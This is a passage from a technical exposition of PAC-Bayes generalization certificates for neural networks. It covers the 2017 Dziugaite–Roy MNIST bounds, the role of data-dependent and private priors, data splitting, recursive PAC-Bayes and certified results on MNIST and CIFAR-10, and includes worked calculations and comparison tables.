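The extra term is needed because a prior may not depend on the data, and here the data determine λ. Dziugaite and Roy solved this with a union bound, as Langford and Caruana had done. They allowed only the values λ = 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, … and gave the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the allowed failure probability, so the bound holds for every value on the grid at once. They let λ vary continuously during optimisation, then rounded it to whichever neighbouring grid value gave the better bound.

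This freedom adds little to the bound. At the starting value of λ, e^(−6), the index j is about 370, and choosing from the grid adds about 12 nats. The usual term for the sample size and δ brings the total to about 27 nats, and other plausible values of λ change it by only a few.

The grid has to be fine, however, because λ affects every weight's contribution to the KL divergence. If the optimiser has found the best λ for a network with 471,000 weights, rounding it to the nearest grid point adds at most about 3 nats to the divergence. With a grid ten times coarser, rounding could add about 300 nats.

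The surrogate loss of Q is an average over infinitely many networks and has no formula, so the algorithm samples one network at each step. For each weight, it draws a random number from a standard Gaussian, multiplies it by the weight's current standard deviation, and adds the result to the weight's mean. It then computes this network's loss on the training images and differentiates it with respect to the means and variances. Each gradient is noisy but correct on average. Dziugaite and Roy took 200,000 such steps, with a smaller step size for the last 50,000.

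The loss term of the objective lowers a weight's variance where noise would increase the loss. The KL term moves every variance towards λ and every mean back towards its initial value, so a weight with no influence on the loss returns to its prior distribution. In a draft of their paper, Langford and Caruana had suggested moving the means as an improvement, and Dziugaite and Roy found that they could not get bounds as tight without doing so.

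We can calculate how the optimiser balances the surrogate loss against the square-root term. For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the KL divergence ends at 5,144 nats. At that point, one more nat raises the square-root term by about 0.000021. Multiplied by the 55,000 images, this is about 1.15 units of surrogate loss, a little more than the loss of one image on the decision threshold. The optimiser therefore makes the network noisier if, for each nat this removes, the total surrogate loss rises by no more than about the loss of one such image.

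The KL term in Hinton and van Camp's objective was linear instead of under a square root. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a linear version, in which each nat adds 1/n, or 0.000018, to the objective. They found that it made no difference, probably because a nat adds nearly the same amount under the square root. The square root also has an advantage early in the optimisation, when its bound is far above 1. It still has a useful slope there, while the exact bound from kl inversion is capped at 1 and barely responds to improvements.

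### From the optimised distribution to a certificate

Dziugaite and Roy used the objective only for training and computed the final certificate from the error count by kl inversion. They estimated the stochastic network's empirical risk by Monte Carlo sampling, measuring the training error of each of 150,000 weight settings drawn from Q, which takes more than eight billion classifications.

The average over these draws could be too low by chance, so they replaced it with an upper limit on the true average. With probability at least 0.99, the binary kl between the sampled average and the true average is at most ln(200)/150,000, or 0.000035. For an error near 2.7%, this adds about 0.14 percentage points. With 1,000 draws, it would have added about 2 points, and the final certificate would have been over 19% instead of 16.1%.

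Here is the full calculation for the network with 600 hidden units. The stochastic network's training error, including the Monte Carlo margin, is 0.028. The complexity term is

(5,144 + 27) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094.

The certificate is the largest q with kl(0.028‖q) ≤ 0.094, which is 0.161. Dziugaite and Roy found it with five steps of Newton's method. The square-root form would have given 0.028 + √(0.094/2) ≈ 0.245, so solving the inequality exactly lowers the certificate by more than 8 percentage points without further training.

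Dziugaite and Roy did this for six networks trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels.

| Hidden layers | SGD training error | SGD test error | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
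| 2 × 600 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 0.7% | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

All six certificates on true labels are far below the 50% error of guessing, even though every network has more weights than training images, up to 43 times more. The certificates are still several times higher than the error on test images. They also apply to a slightly worse predictor than the one SGD produced, because the noise roughly doubles the test error.

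The certificates depend only weakly on network size. The largest network has five times as many weights as the first, while its KL divergence is two thirds larger. The first network's KL divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or less than a kilobyte, whereas storing its weights as 32-bit numbers takes nearly two megabytes.

Dziugaite and Roy tested only fully connected networks on one easy two-class task, and they listed other datasets, more classes and convolutional networks as open questions. Alquier still calls the result a milestone, because earlier applications of PAC-Bayes to neural networks had not produced tight bounds for deep ones.

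### The control with random labels

As a control, Dziugaite and Roy gave each image a random label and trained the 600-unit network until it had memorised nearly all the labels, which took 120 passes through the data instead of 20. They then ran the same optimisation with a smaller step size and 500,000 steps. The KL divergence ended at 201,131 nats, 39 times as large as for the same architecture with true labels. The square-root term alone was 1.35, so the certificate was vacuous, whereas the same procedure gave a low certificate for the network trained on true labels.

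Hinton and van Camp had written that networks generalize well when the weights contain much less information than the outputs of the training cases. The table fits this remark. A two-class label carries at most one bit, so 55,000 labels carry at most about 38,000 nats. The KL divergence is about 13% of that maximum for the true labels. For the random labels it is more than five times the maximum, so transmitting those labels would have taken far fewer nats than transmitting the noisy weights.

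The figure of 201,131 also reflects a failure of the search. Dziugaite and Roy remark that, ideally, the optimiser would have let the training error rise to nearly 50% and reduced the KL divergence to nearly zero. The posterior would then be the prior, and the certificate would be about 52%. Instead, the optimiser stopped at a training error of 11.2% and a very large divergence, so the control doesn't measure the best certificate for random labels. Any certificate below 50% would be false, because every predictor has a true risk of exactly 50% on random labels. The theorem allows false certificates for at most 3.5% of samples.

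### Why a wide region of good weights is cheap

Dziugaite and Roy started from the working hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only if a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Such solutions are called *flat minima*. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had built a training method on this idea in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). Their method looks for the weight setting surrounded by the largest box, with one edge per weight, within which the training error stays tolerable. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is the sum of the negative logarithms of the edge lengths, so doubling one edge saves one bit. In a sharp minimum, the error rises quickly in every direction, so every weight has to be described precisely. Their later journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight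 space in which the error remains approximately constant.

The KL divergence measures much the same thing with a Gaussian in place of a box. If the training error stays low even when the noise is nearly as wide as the prior, the posterior Q can stay close to the prior, which keeps the certificate small. Around a sharp minimum, Q must be narrow to keep the training error low, and each weight with narrow noise adds to the divergence.

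On average, the weights in the 600-unit network needed very little precision. The KL divergence of 5,144 nats amounts to 0.011 nats per weight. If it were spread evenly over all the weights and no mean had moved, each weight would keep about 90% of the prior's standard deviation. The prior's standard deviation started at 0.05, slightly more than the spread of the initial weights.

Flatness alone isn't enough, because the KL divergence also grows with the distance between the posterior mean and the initial weights, so even a wide region gives a large KL divergence if it is far from them. In *Deep Neural Networks*, a set of slides on the result, Roy (2017) says that the size, flatness and location of the minima together imply generalization on MNIST.

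Dziugaite and Roy checked whether the SGD solution lay within the region that the optimisation found. They compared its distance from the centre of Q with the distances of 10,000 random draws from Q, measured in units of each weight's noise standard deviation. For every network trained on true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the centre than all of the draws, so it did lie within the region. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with 471,000 weights practically every draw lies about 690 units from the centre. The SGD solution therefore passes the test if its weights are, in the root-mean-square sense, clearly less than one noise standard deviation from the centre. With random labels, the optimisation moved the weights far from the SGD solution.

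*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which the weights tolerate very little noise. It argues that the tolerable noise shrinks rapidly with width and depth, making the KL divergence so large that the bound is vacuous for deep networks. The MNIST networks avoided this because a KL divergence a thousandth of the predicted order of magnitude was enough for them. One likely reason is that the argument requires the noisy network's outputs to stay almost unchanged, whereas the error count depends only on which side of the threshold they fall.

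A certificate of this kind covers one region that the optimiser found. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) contrasts it with minima stability bounds, a second family of flatness bounds. These rely on the fact that SGD with a large step size settles stably only at sufficiently flat minima, and they are meant to bound the error of all such minima at once.

Width measured in weight space depends on how the weights are scaled, which is a known defect. In a network of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input and which Dziugaite and Roy also used, we can multiply all the weights entering a unit by 10 and divide the weights leaving it by 10 without changing the function the network computes. The KL divergence, however, can change enormously. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh and colleagues, 2017) uses such rescalings to object to flatness as an explanation for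 generalization. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, used them to tighten certificates. They proved that the bound remains valid with the smallest KL divergence over all rescalings of the prior and the posterior, and gave an algorithm that finds this minimum. On MNIST networks and a CIFAR-10 network, the divergence typically fell to a quarter of its original value and the bound to half, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. If the same reduction had been available for the 600-unit network of 2017, its certificate would have been about 8% instead of 16.1%.

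## Why does the prior decide the certificate, and how may it use data?

Most of the gap between the 2017 certificates and the networks' actual error came from the KL divergence. The stochastic network with 600 hidden units had an empirical risk of 2.8% and a certificate of 16.1%. With the same empirical risk and a divergence of zero, its certificate would have been about 3.3%. Changing the posterior can reduce the divergence only by a limited amount, because the posterior has to fit the data. The prior is free of that constraint, and any prior chosen independently of the evaluation data gives a valid certificate. After 2017, work on tighter certificates therefore focused largely on finding better priors.

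### The cost of distance and of precision

Take a network with d weights, a Gaussian prior with mean w₀ and the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and a Gaussian posterior with mean w and standard deviation sᵢ for weight i. The single-weight formula then adds up to

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ½ Σᵢ [sᵢ²/σ² − 1 − ln(sᵢ²/σ²)],

where ‖w − w₀‖² is the sum of the squared distances between the means. The distance term grows with how far training has carried the weights from the prior mean, in units of the prior's standard deviation. The width term is zero only if every sᵢ equals σ, and it grows when the posterior is narrower or wider than the prior.

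A wide prior makes distance cheap but makes a narrow posterior expensive. Suppose that every weight has the same posterior standard deviation s, and let a be the root-mean-square distance between the means. The best compromise is σ² = a² + s², which gives

KL(Q‖P) = (d/2) ln(1 + a²/s²).

So the cost per weight depends only on how large the distance is compared with the noise that the weight tolerates.

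For example, suppose a network has 100,000 weights that tolerate noise of s = 0.02 and are each a distance a = 0.01 from the prior mean. The divergence is about 11,200 nats. With 55,000 examples, an empirical risk of 2% and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 24%. If we move the prior mean so that a falls to 0.002, the divergence drops to about 500 nats and the certificate to 4.5%. Reducing the distance by a factor of 5 reduces the divergence by a factor of 22 because the divergence is nearly proportional to a² when a is small compared with s.

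The prior matters more when the network tolerates less noise in its weights. If the same network tolerated noise of only 0.002, the certificate would be 96% with the distant prior and 52% with the close one. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, describe this as the obstacle to certifying anything close to the network that SGD produces. The posterior must then be concentrated tightly around the trained weights, and the divergence becomes very large unless the prior predicts those weights accurately.

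### Starting from the initial weights

Dziugaite and Roy had already shortened the distance by centring their prior at the random weights from which training started. This is legitimate because those weights are generated randomly, without using the data. They attribute the advantage over a prior centred at zero to the symmetries of a network.

Renumbering the units in a hidden layer, and moving their weights with them, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so every trained network has that many equivalent copies in weight space. A prior centred at zero gives all the copies the same density, while the Gaussian posterior is centred on just one of them. Dziugaite and Roy prove that spreading the posterior evenly over the copies would lower the divergence without changing any predictions. The saving is at most the logarithm of the number of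 copies, about 3,240 nats for 600 units. But the divergence of a mixture with that many components is too hard to compute.

Centring the prior at the random initialization can avoid this calculation. Each hidden unit starts with its own incoming weights, and if SGD rarely exchanges the roles of two units, the solution stays near one particular copy, which the prior already favours.

The starting values also matter. In the 600-unit network they come from a Gaussian cut off at two standard deviations, which leaves a spread of about 0.035. With posterior noise of 0.05 and a prior centred at zero, the starting weights alone would add about 95,000 nats to the KL term, enough to make the certificate vacuous. The optimiser can reduce this amount by pulling weights towards zero, but only where doing so doesn't harm the predictions. If the prior is centred at the starting weights instead, they add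 nothing to the KL term.

Random initial weights contain no information about the task, so a prior centred on them is still as far from the trained weights as training moved them. Shortening that distance further requires information about the data.

### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

The grid of prior variances in the 2017 method is a simple, valid way to use data in choosing the prior. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that the same union bound works for any countable list of priors P₁, P₂, … fixed before seeing the data. Choosing Pᵢ afterwards adds ln(1/pᵢ) nats to the divergence term, where pᵢ is the share of the failure probability assigned to Pᵢ. Using the weighted mixture of all the priors as a single prior gives the same guarantee, because its divergence from Q exceeds that of Pᵢ by at most ln(1/pᵢ).

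Choosing a single number this way, such as a common variance, adds only a small penalty, which was about 12 nats in 2017. The penalty is far too large for the prior means. With just two candidate means for each of 471,000 weights, there would be 2^471,000 possible priors, and the penalty for choosing one would be about 326,000 nats.

### A prior that depends only slightly on each example

Under the theorem, the prior may depend on the data distribution but not on the sample drawn from it. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor used this in 2013 to pair a Gibbs posterior, which favours weights with low empirical risk, with a prior of the same form that uses the true risk instead. Nobody can compute this prior, but they proved an upper bound on its divergence from the posterior that does not require knowing the distribution.

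Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, explain why the resulting bound is loose. It depends on the data only through τ, the strength with which the posterior favours low risk. At the values of τ needed to fit real data, the posterior generalizes on real labels but overfits random ones. The limit on the divergence is the same in both cases, so it must be large enough for the random labels. If τ equals the number of examples, each training error lowers a network's density by a factor of e. With 55,000 examples, the certificate is then about 40% even at zero empirical risk.

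Dziugaite and Roy instead let the prior depend on the sample, but only weakly on any one example. They used *differential privacy*, a standard from data protection. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example in its input changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If such an algorithm chooses the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

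kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

The correction comes from a 2015 result by Dwork and colleagues. It applies to any event that involves both the sample and the privately chosen prior, such as the PAC-Bayes bound failing for that prior. Apart from a small extra probability, such an event is at most e^k times as likely as it would be if the prior came from a separate sample, where k = ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(4/δ)/2). To compensate, we require a failure probability smaller by the factor e^k, which adds k nats to the bound.

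With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 310 nats for ε = 0.1 and 7,000 nats for ε = 0.5. For ε = 1 it is nearly 28,000 nats, which makes the certificate useless, so in practice ε has to be around 0.1 or less.

A single draw from a Gibbs distribution meets this requirement if the distribution depends weakly enough on each example. For ε = 0.1 and a loss between 0 and 1, one example may change the unnormalised density by at most about 5%, but 55,000 examples together can still move the prior a long way towards good weights.

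Exact sampling from a Gibbs distribution is intractable for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step. Under technical conditions, its distribution approaches the Gibbs distribution as the number of steps grows. After finitely many steps, however, existing proofs give only a weaker kind of privacy that allows a small probability of larger leaks. Dziugaite and Roy therefore proved that the prior mean need not be private if its distribution is close to that of a private mean in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far draws from one distribution must move to become draws from the other. Closeness is enough because small shifts of the prior mean change the KL divergence only a little.

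This still leaves a gap between theory and practice, because someone has to show that SGLD has come close to its limit. The gap also appears in the companion paper, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*. Entropy-SGD is a training algorithm by Chaudhari and colleagues that looks for weights surrounded by a wide region of low loss. Dziugaite and Roy proved that optimising its objective is equivalent to choosing the mean of a Gaussian prior to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, with the Gibbs posterior as Q. The theorem does not apply, because the algorithm uses the whole training set to choose the prior. The bound also fails in experiments, since the algorithm quickly reaches zero training error on random labels.

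Dziugaite and Roy repaired the method by choosing the prior mean with SGLD. Since they could not easily measure how close SGLD was to its limit, they ran it far past the point where it seemed to have converged, assumed that it had, and described the resulting bounds as optimistic. They let privacy add at most about 0.2 percentage points to the error bound. Under that restriction, the networks had a test error of 3% to 8% on MNIST, five to ten times that of the best networks. The bounds were tighter than those from 2017, but they are not strictly certificates because their confidence level depends on the unchecked assumption that SGLD had converged.

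### Fitting the prior on part of the data

We can avoid this problem by splitting the data, fitting the prior on m of the n examples and computing the certificate on the other n − m. The ordinary theorem then applies without correction, and the posterior may still use all n examples. In *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace data splitting to Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, who proposed it in the mid-2000s. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues returned to data-dependent priors in 2012.

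Using data to train the prior leaves fewer examples for the bound. If half the data goes to the prior, each nat of divergence counts twice as much, so the divergence has to fall by more than half for the split to help. In the example with 100,000 weights, suppose that using half of the 55,000 examples for the prior reduces the distance from 0.01 to 0.002. The certificate is then 5.9%, compared with 24% for the distant prior and all the data. With a less successful prior, the split could make the certificate worse, and Wu and colleagues report that Ambroladze and colleagues had already found that it does not always help.

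### The best possible prior and the best split

To find out when a split helps, Dziugaite and colleagues first asked what the ideal prior would be if someone knew the data distribution. They used a version of the lambda bound in which λ is fixed in advance, because its average over samples depends on the prior only through the average KL divergence. Suppose a learning algorithm turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S), and let P* be the average of these posteriors over all possible samples. For any prior P,

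average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is zero when P = P* and positive otherwise, so P* is the best prior that does not depend on the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues call it the *oracle prior* because computing it requires the unknown distribution. They credit the observation to Langford and Blum (2003).

Even the oracle prior leaves a KL term in the bound. The average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) over samples is the mutual information between the weights and the sample, which measures how much the weights depend on the sample the algorithm received. For a single weight whose trained value varies between samples with standard deviation v, and whose posterior noise has standard deviation s, this average is ½ ln(1 + v²/s²) if both variations are Gaussian. This is the earlier formula with the spread between samples in place of the distance to the prior mean. Knowing the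 data distribution therefore removes the avoidable part of that distance, but not the part caused by variation between samples.

Those accidents can be large enough to make the best data-free prior useless. Dziugaite and colleagues constructed an example with 100 training points, adapted from one by Nagarajan and Kolter. Each input has a part that reveals the label and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise. A linear classifier passes over the data once, and at step t it adds the t-th input to its weights, multiplied by the input's label and by 1/t. Most of the noise that the data add to the weights therefore comes from the early inputs, with the first accounting for 61% of its variance and the first 24 for 98%.

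With the oracle prior, the average bound is at least 1.1, which is vacuous even though the classifier is accurate. If the prior depends on the first 24 examples and the bound uses the other 76, the average bound is about 0.15. Even full knowledge of the distribution could not replace those 24 examples, because the bound has to account for their particular noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues also derived the exact condition under which a split beats the oracle prior on average. The split must reduce the average divergence per evaluation example by more than a small term for the confidence parameter, plus a penalty if the posterior makes more errors on the evaluation examples than on the whole sample. The best examples to use for the prior are therefore those that most influence the final weights, which in the toy problem are the earliest ones.

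Dziugaite and colleagues then tested whether the same holds for neural networks trained by SGD. The posterior was a Gaussian centred at the weights that SGD reached on all the data. The ideal prior mean would be the average of those final weights over all samples that share the same first fraction α of the data. Nobody can compute this average, so they approximated it with a second run of SGD on only that fraction. Both runs began from the same initial weights and processed the fraction in the same order during the first pass. The prior mean was the second run's weights at the stopping point where they were closest to the main run's final weights. A union bound covered the choice of stopping point and loosened the certificate only negligibly.

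To test this approximation, they also ran SGD on the shared first part followed by fresh examples that the main run had not used. The weights from such a run are an unbiased estimate of the ideal prior mean. With small α, the fresh examples brought the prior closer to the final weights, but by α = 0.4 this advantage had disappeared in all three settings they tried, which were a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network (LeNet-5) on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Most of the variation in where SGD ends up therefore seems to arise early in training.

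They found the best split by varying α, the fraction of the training data used for the prior. For each α they computed the squared distance between the prior mean and the final weights, divided by the number of examples left for the bound. The best α was above 0.2 for the fully connected network and between 0 and 0.1 for the convolutional network. It was larger when SGD used smaller batches, which they attribute to the extra randomness. The certificates were always better when the prior used some data than when it used none. The best certificate for a network on the full ten-class MNIST task was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best one published at the time.

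The certificates became looser when SGD trained to a lower training error, which suggests that the late steps add variation that the prior cannot predict. Dziugaite and colleagues also computed a hypothetical bound that gave each weight its ideal prior variance. This bound was substantially tighter for α = 0 but hardly tighter at all for the best α, so with a learnt prior, a single variance shared by all weights was already good enough.

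Minimising the bound instead of keeping the SGD weights gave a certificate on MNIST of 30.3% when the prior used no data and 3.1% when it used 70% of the data.

### Updating the prior in stages

Splitting the data has a disadvantage that the distance formula doesn't show. The bound includes the number of examples used to evaluate it but not the number used to fit the prior, so no term distinguishes a prior fitted on 30,000 examples from one fitted on 30. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to a leak that loses confidence information each time a posterior becomes the next prior.

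Wu and colleagues closed the leak by rewriting the risk of the posterior. For a constant γ between 0 and 1,

R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P).

The last term is the true risk of the prior P, treated as a stochastic network. Suppose we fitted P on a first part of the data, starting from a data-free prior P₀. P is then a posterior relative to P₀, so the ordinary theorem gives a certificate for P that uses the *whole* sample, including the part on which we fitted P. Only the term in brackets, called the *excess loss*, requires P to be a prior, and we bound it with the remaining data. We can apply the same step to the certificate for P, and repeat it for as many stages as we like.

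Bounding the excess loss takes more care than bounding an error count. For each example, we draw one network from Q (the new one) and one from P (the old one), and the excess loss is the new network's error minus γ times the old network's error. With γ = ½, it is 1 if only the new network errs, ½ if both err, 0 if neither errs and −½ if only the old one errs. It varies little if the networks mostly agree and rarely err, but the standard PAC-Bayes-kl bound doesn't take advantage of this. Wu and colleagues therefore write the excess loss as −½ plus three terms that each equal 0 or ½. They use kl inversion to bound the probability that each term is ½, then add up the results.

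Their experiments used 60,000 training examples each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with γ = ½ throughout. They compared the recursive method with a data-free prior and with a prior fitted on half the data. A third baseline, following Mhammedi and colleagues (2019), also trains one ordinary network on the first half. It bounds the risk of Q by adding a bound on that network's risk, which has no KL term, to a bound on Q's excess risk over the network.

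| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Same, with reference network | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
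| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

With two stages, the recursive certificate is worse than the one with a reference network, and it needs more stages to become better. With eight stages, the first two parts of the data had only 469 examples each, and the later parts grew until the last one had 30,000. On MNIST, the first posterior had a test error of 53.2% and a certificate of 61.2%. But each later stage halved the contribution of everything before it, so the first certificate added only about half a percentage point to the final certificate of 15.8%. The KL divergence per evaluation example fell from 0.031 at the second stage to 0.0006 at the last, because each posterior started from a much better prior.

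More stages would not have lowered the certificate much. At the last stage, the bound on the excess loss was 7.4%, and the observed value was 5.0%. If the bound stayed at 7.4% in every further stage, the certificate would converge to 7.4% / (1 − ½) = 14.8%.

Recursion beat the baselines that Wu and colleagues trained, but those baselines were weak. Their prior trained on half the data gave a certificate of 40.8% on MNIST, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues got 3.1% from the same kind of split with a slightly smaller network. The difference probably lies in training, since Dziugaite and colleagues fitted their prior by ordinary SGD and searched over its variance, while Wu and colleagues minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether recursion would improve on a well-tuned split.

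### A prior over datasets

Every method so far measures divergence between distributions over weights. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* proposes measuring it between distributions over datasets instead. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard random model of an unknown data distribution. To draw a network from the prior, we draw a random data distribution and train on it. The posterior works the same way, but its random distributions mix the real examples with a small amount of invented data. In the experiments, the invented data had the weight of 10 examples against 60,000 real ones.

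By the data processing inequality, running the same training algorithm on draws from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. So the divergence between the two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes, whatever the size of the network. The paper computes this divergence by dividing the space of examples into 256 cells and comparing how much probability each process gives to each cell. It reports MNIST certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% for three convolutional networks with up to 4.2 million weights and test errors of 0.8% to 1.0%. The weight-space bounds it gives for comparison reach 947%, but they use a prior centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, and none of the optimisation from 2017.

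The proof has a gap that invalidates the result. The data processing inequality requires the full divergence between the two Dirichlet processes, but the proof calculates the divergence after dividing the examples into cells, which can only make it smaller. When the invented data come from a continuous distribution, as in the proposal, the full divergence is infinite, because a dataset drawn from the prior almost never contains any of the real images, while one drawn from the posterior always does. The calculation with cells would be valid for a training algorithm that received only the share of examples in each cell, but these networks train on the images themselves.

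The error is obvious when there is only one cell, which is possible because the paper's theorem allows any division into cells. The divergence is then exactly zero, so the certificate for every network would be its empirical risk plus about 0.9 percentage points. A network that had memorised 60,000 random labels in ten classes would receive a certificate of about 1%, although its true risk is 90%.

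## What brought the certificates closer to the test error?

Two ways to tighten the 2017 certificate are to minimise a better bound during training and to start from a better prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried both on the same networks, so their results show how much each contributes.

### Three objectives and a bounded loss

Dziugaite and Roy minimised the square-root bound, which is loose when errors are rare. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared it with the quadratic and lambda bounds, which are tighter when the risk is below 25%. Training with the lambda bound alternates between updating the posterior and updating λ, which starts at 1.

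All three objectives need a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and has a useful gradient. A ten-class network outputs a probability for each class, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues raised every probability below 0.00001 to that value and divided the loss by ln 100,000, about 11.5.

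This *bounded cross-entropy* is usually much smaller than the error count. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and another class 0.4, its answer counts as a full error, but the bounded cross-entropy is only about 0.10. The surrogate loss of 2017 was never below the error rate, but this one usually is, so the final value of the objective does not bound the error rate. The certificate has to be calculated separately, from the error count.

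The rest of the method is close to the 2017 one. Training again updates the means and standard deviations of the Gaussian posterior using *reparametrised gradients*, which are computed through randomly sampled weights. To keep each standard deviation σ positive, the algorithm adjusts a number ρ and sets σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). The final certificate again uses 150,000 sampled networks, kl inversion and a confidence of 96.5%.

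The data-free prior is centred at the random initial weights. For the learnt prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on half of the 60,000 MNIST training images and used its weights as the prior means. Such networks overfitted easily, so the team used dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. They then trained the posterior, starting from the prior, on all 60,000 images, but computed the certificate from only the 30,000 that had not been used to train the prior.

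### The prior mattered far more than the objective

The table gives results for all ten digits. Each cell contains the certificate, followed by the stochastic network's error on the 10,000 test images. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units, and the convolutional network has four layers of weights.

| Network and prior | Quadratic | Lambda | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|
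| Fully connected, data-free | 31.6% / 9.2% | 32.8% / 7.3% | 33.0% / 14.1% |
| Fully connected, learnt | 2.8% / 2.0% | 3.5% / 2.0% | 2.8% / 2.3% |
| Convolutional, data-free | 21.7% / 5.1% | 22.0% / 4.0% | 22.8% / 8.7% |
| Convolutional, learnt | 1.6% / 1.0% | 1.9% / 1.1% | 1.7% / 1.2% |

With a data-free prior, the certificates from the best and worst objectives differ by only 1.5 percentage points for the fully connected network and 1.1 for the convolutional one. Learning the prior lowers the quadratic objective's certificate by 29 points for the first network and 20 for the second. Dziugaite and colleagues had seen a similar drop on MNIST.

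The KL divergence accounts for the difference. With the quadratic objective, the fully connected network's posterior had a divergence of about 8,300 nats from the data-free prior, or 0.14 nats per image used to compute the certificate. With the learnt prior, the divergence was only about 30 nats, or 0.001 per image.

The choice of objective changed the network's test error more than its certificate. With a data-free prior, the square-root objective kept the fully connected posterior closest to the prior, at a KL divergence of about 4,900 nats, and the test error was 14.1%. With the lambda objective, the divergence was about 11,100 nats and the test error was 7.3%. The certificates are nearly equal because the lambda objective's lower empirical risk almost offsets its larger divergence.

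The 16.1% certificate of 2017 was for an easier two-class task, so it is not comparable with these figures. A ten-digit network can do that task by merging its labels, which can only remove errors. A fairer comparison is with the private priors that Dziugaite and Roy tried in 2018 on the same fully connected architecture and all ten digits. Their tightest certificate was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%, and a network with a test error of 6% had a certificate of 65%.

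Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues also used the quadratic objective to obtain the first non-vacuous certificates for the error rate when an adversary may alter each image by a limited amount (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, 2024).

### Larger networks on CIFAR-10

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then certified convolutional networks with about 6, 10 and 13 million weights on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 training images, and random guessing has a 90% error rate on it. The team used only priors learnt from 50% or 70% of the training images.

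| Layers | Data for prior | Test error of prior mean | Quadratic | Lambda | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 25.2% | 30.3% / 24.5% | 37.3% / 23.1% | 29.0% / 25.4% |
| 9 | 70% | 21.7% | 25.0% / 21.4% | 31.3% / 20.8% | 23.8% / 21.6% |
| 13 | 50% | 19.1% | 22.6% / 18.1% | 27.4% / 17.4% | 21.3% / 18.8% |
| 13 | 70% | 15.9% | 18.3% / 15.7% | 21.8% / 15.4% | 17.6% / 15.9% |
| 15 | 50% | 16.9% | 21.7% / 16.7% | 27.1% / 16.2% | 19.5% / 16.9% |
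| 15 | 70% | 14.9% | 18.1% / 14.6% | 21.2% / 14.4% | 16.7% / 14.8% |

The largest network has the tightest certificate, 16.7%, which is about two points above its test error. Training the prior on 70% of the images instead of 50% lowered every certificate, even though this left only 15,000 images for computing the certificates instead of 25,000.

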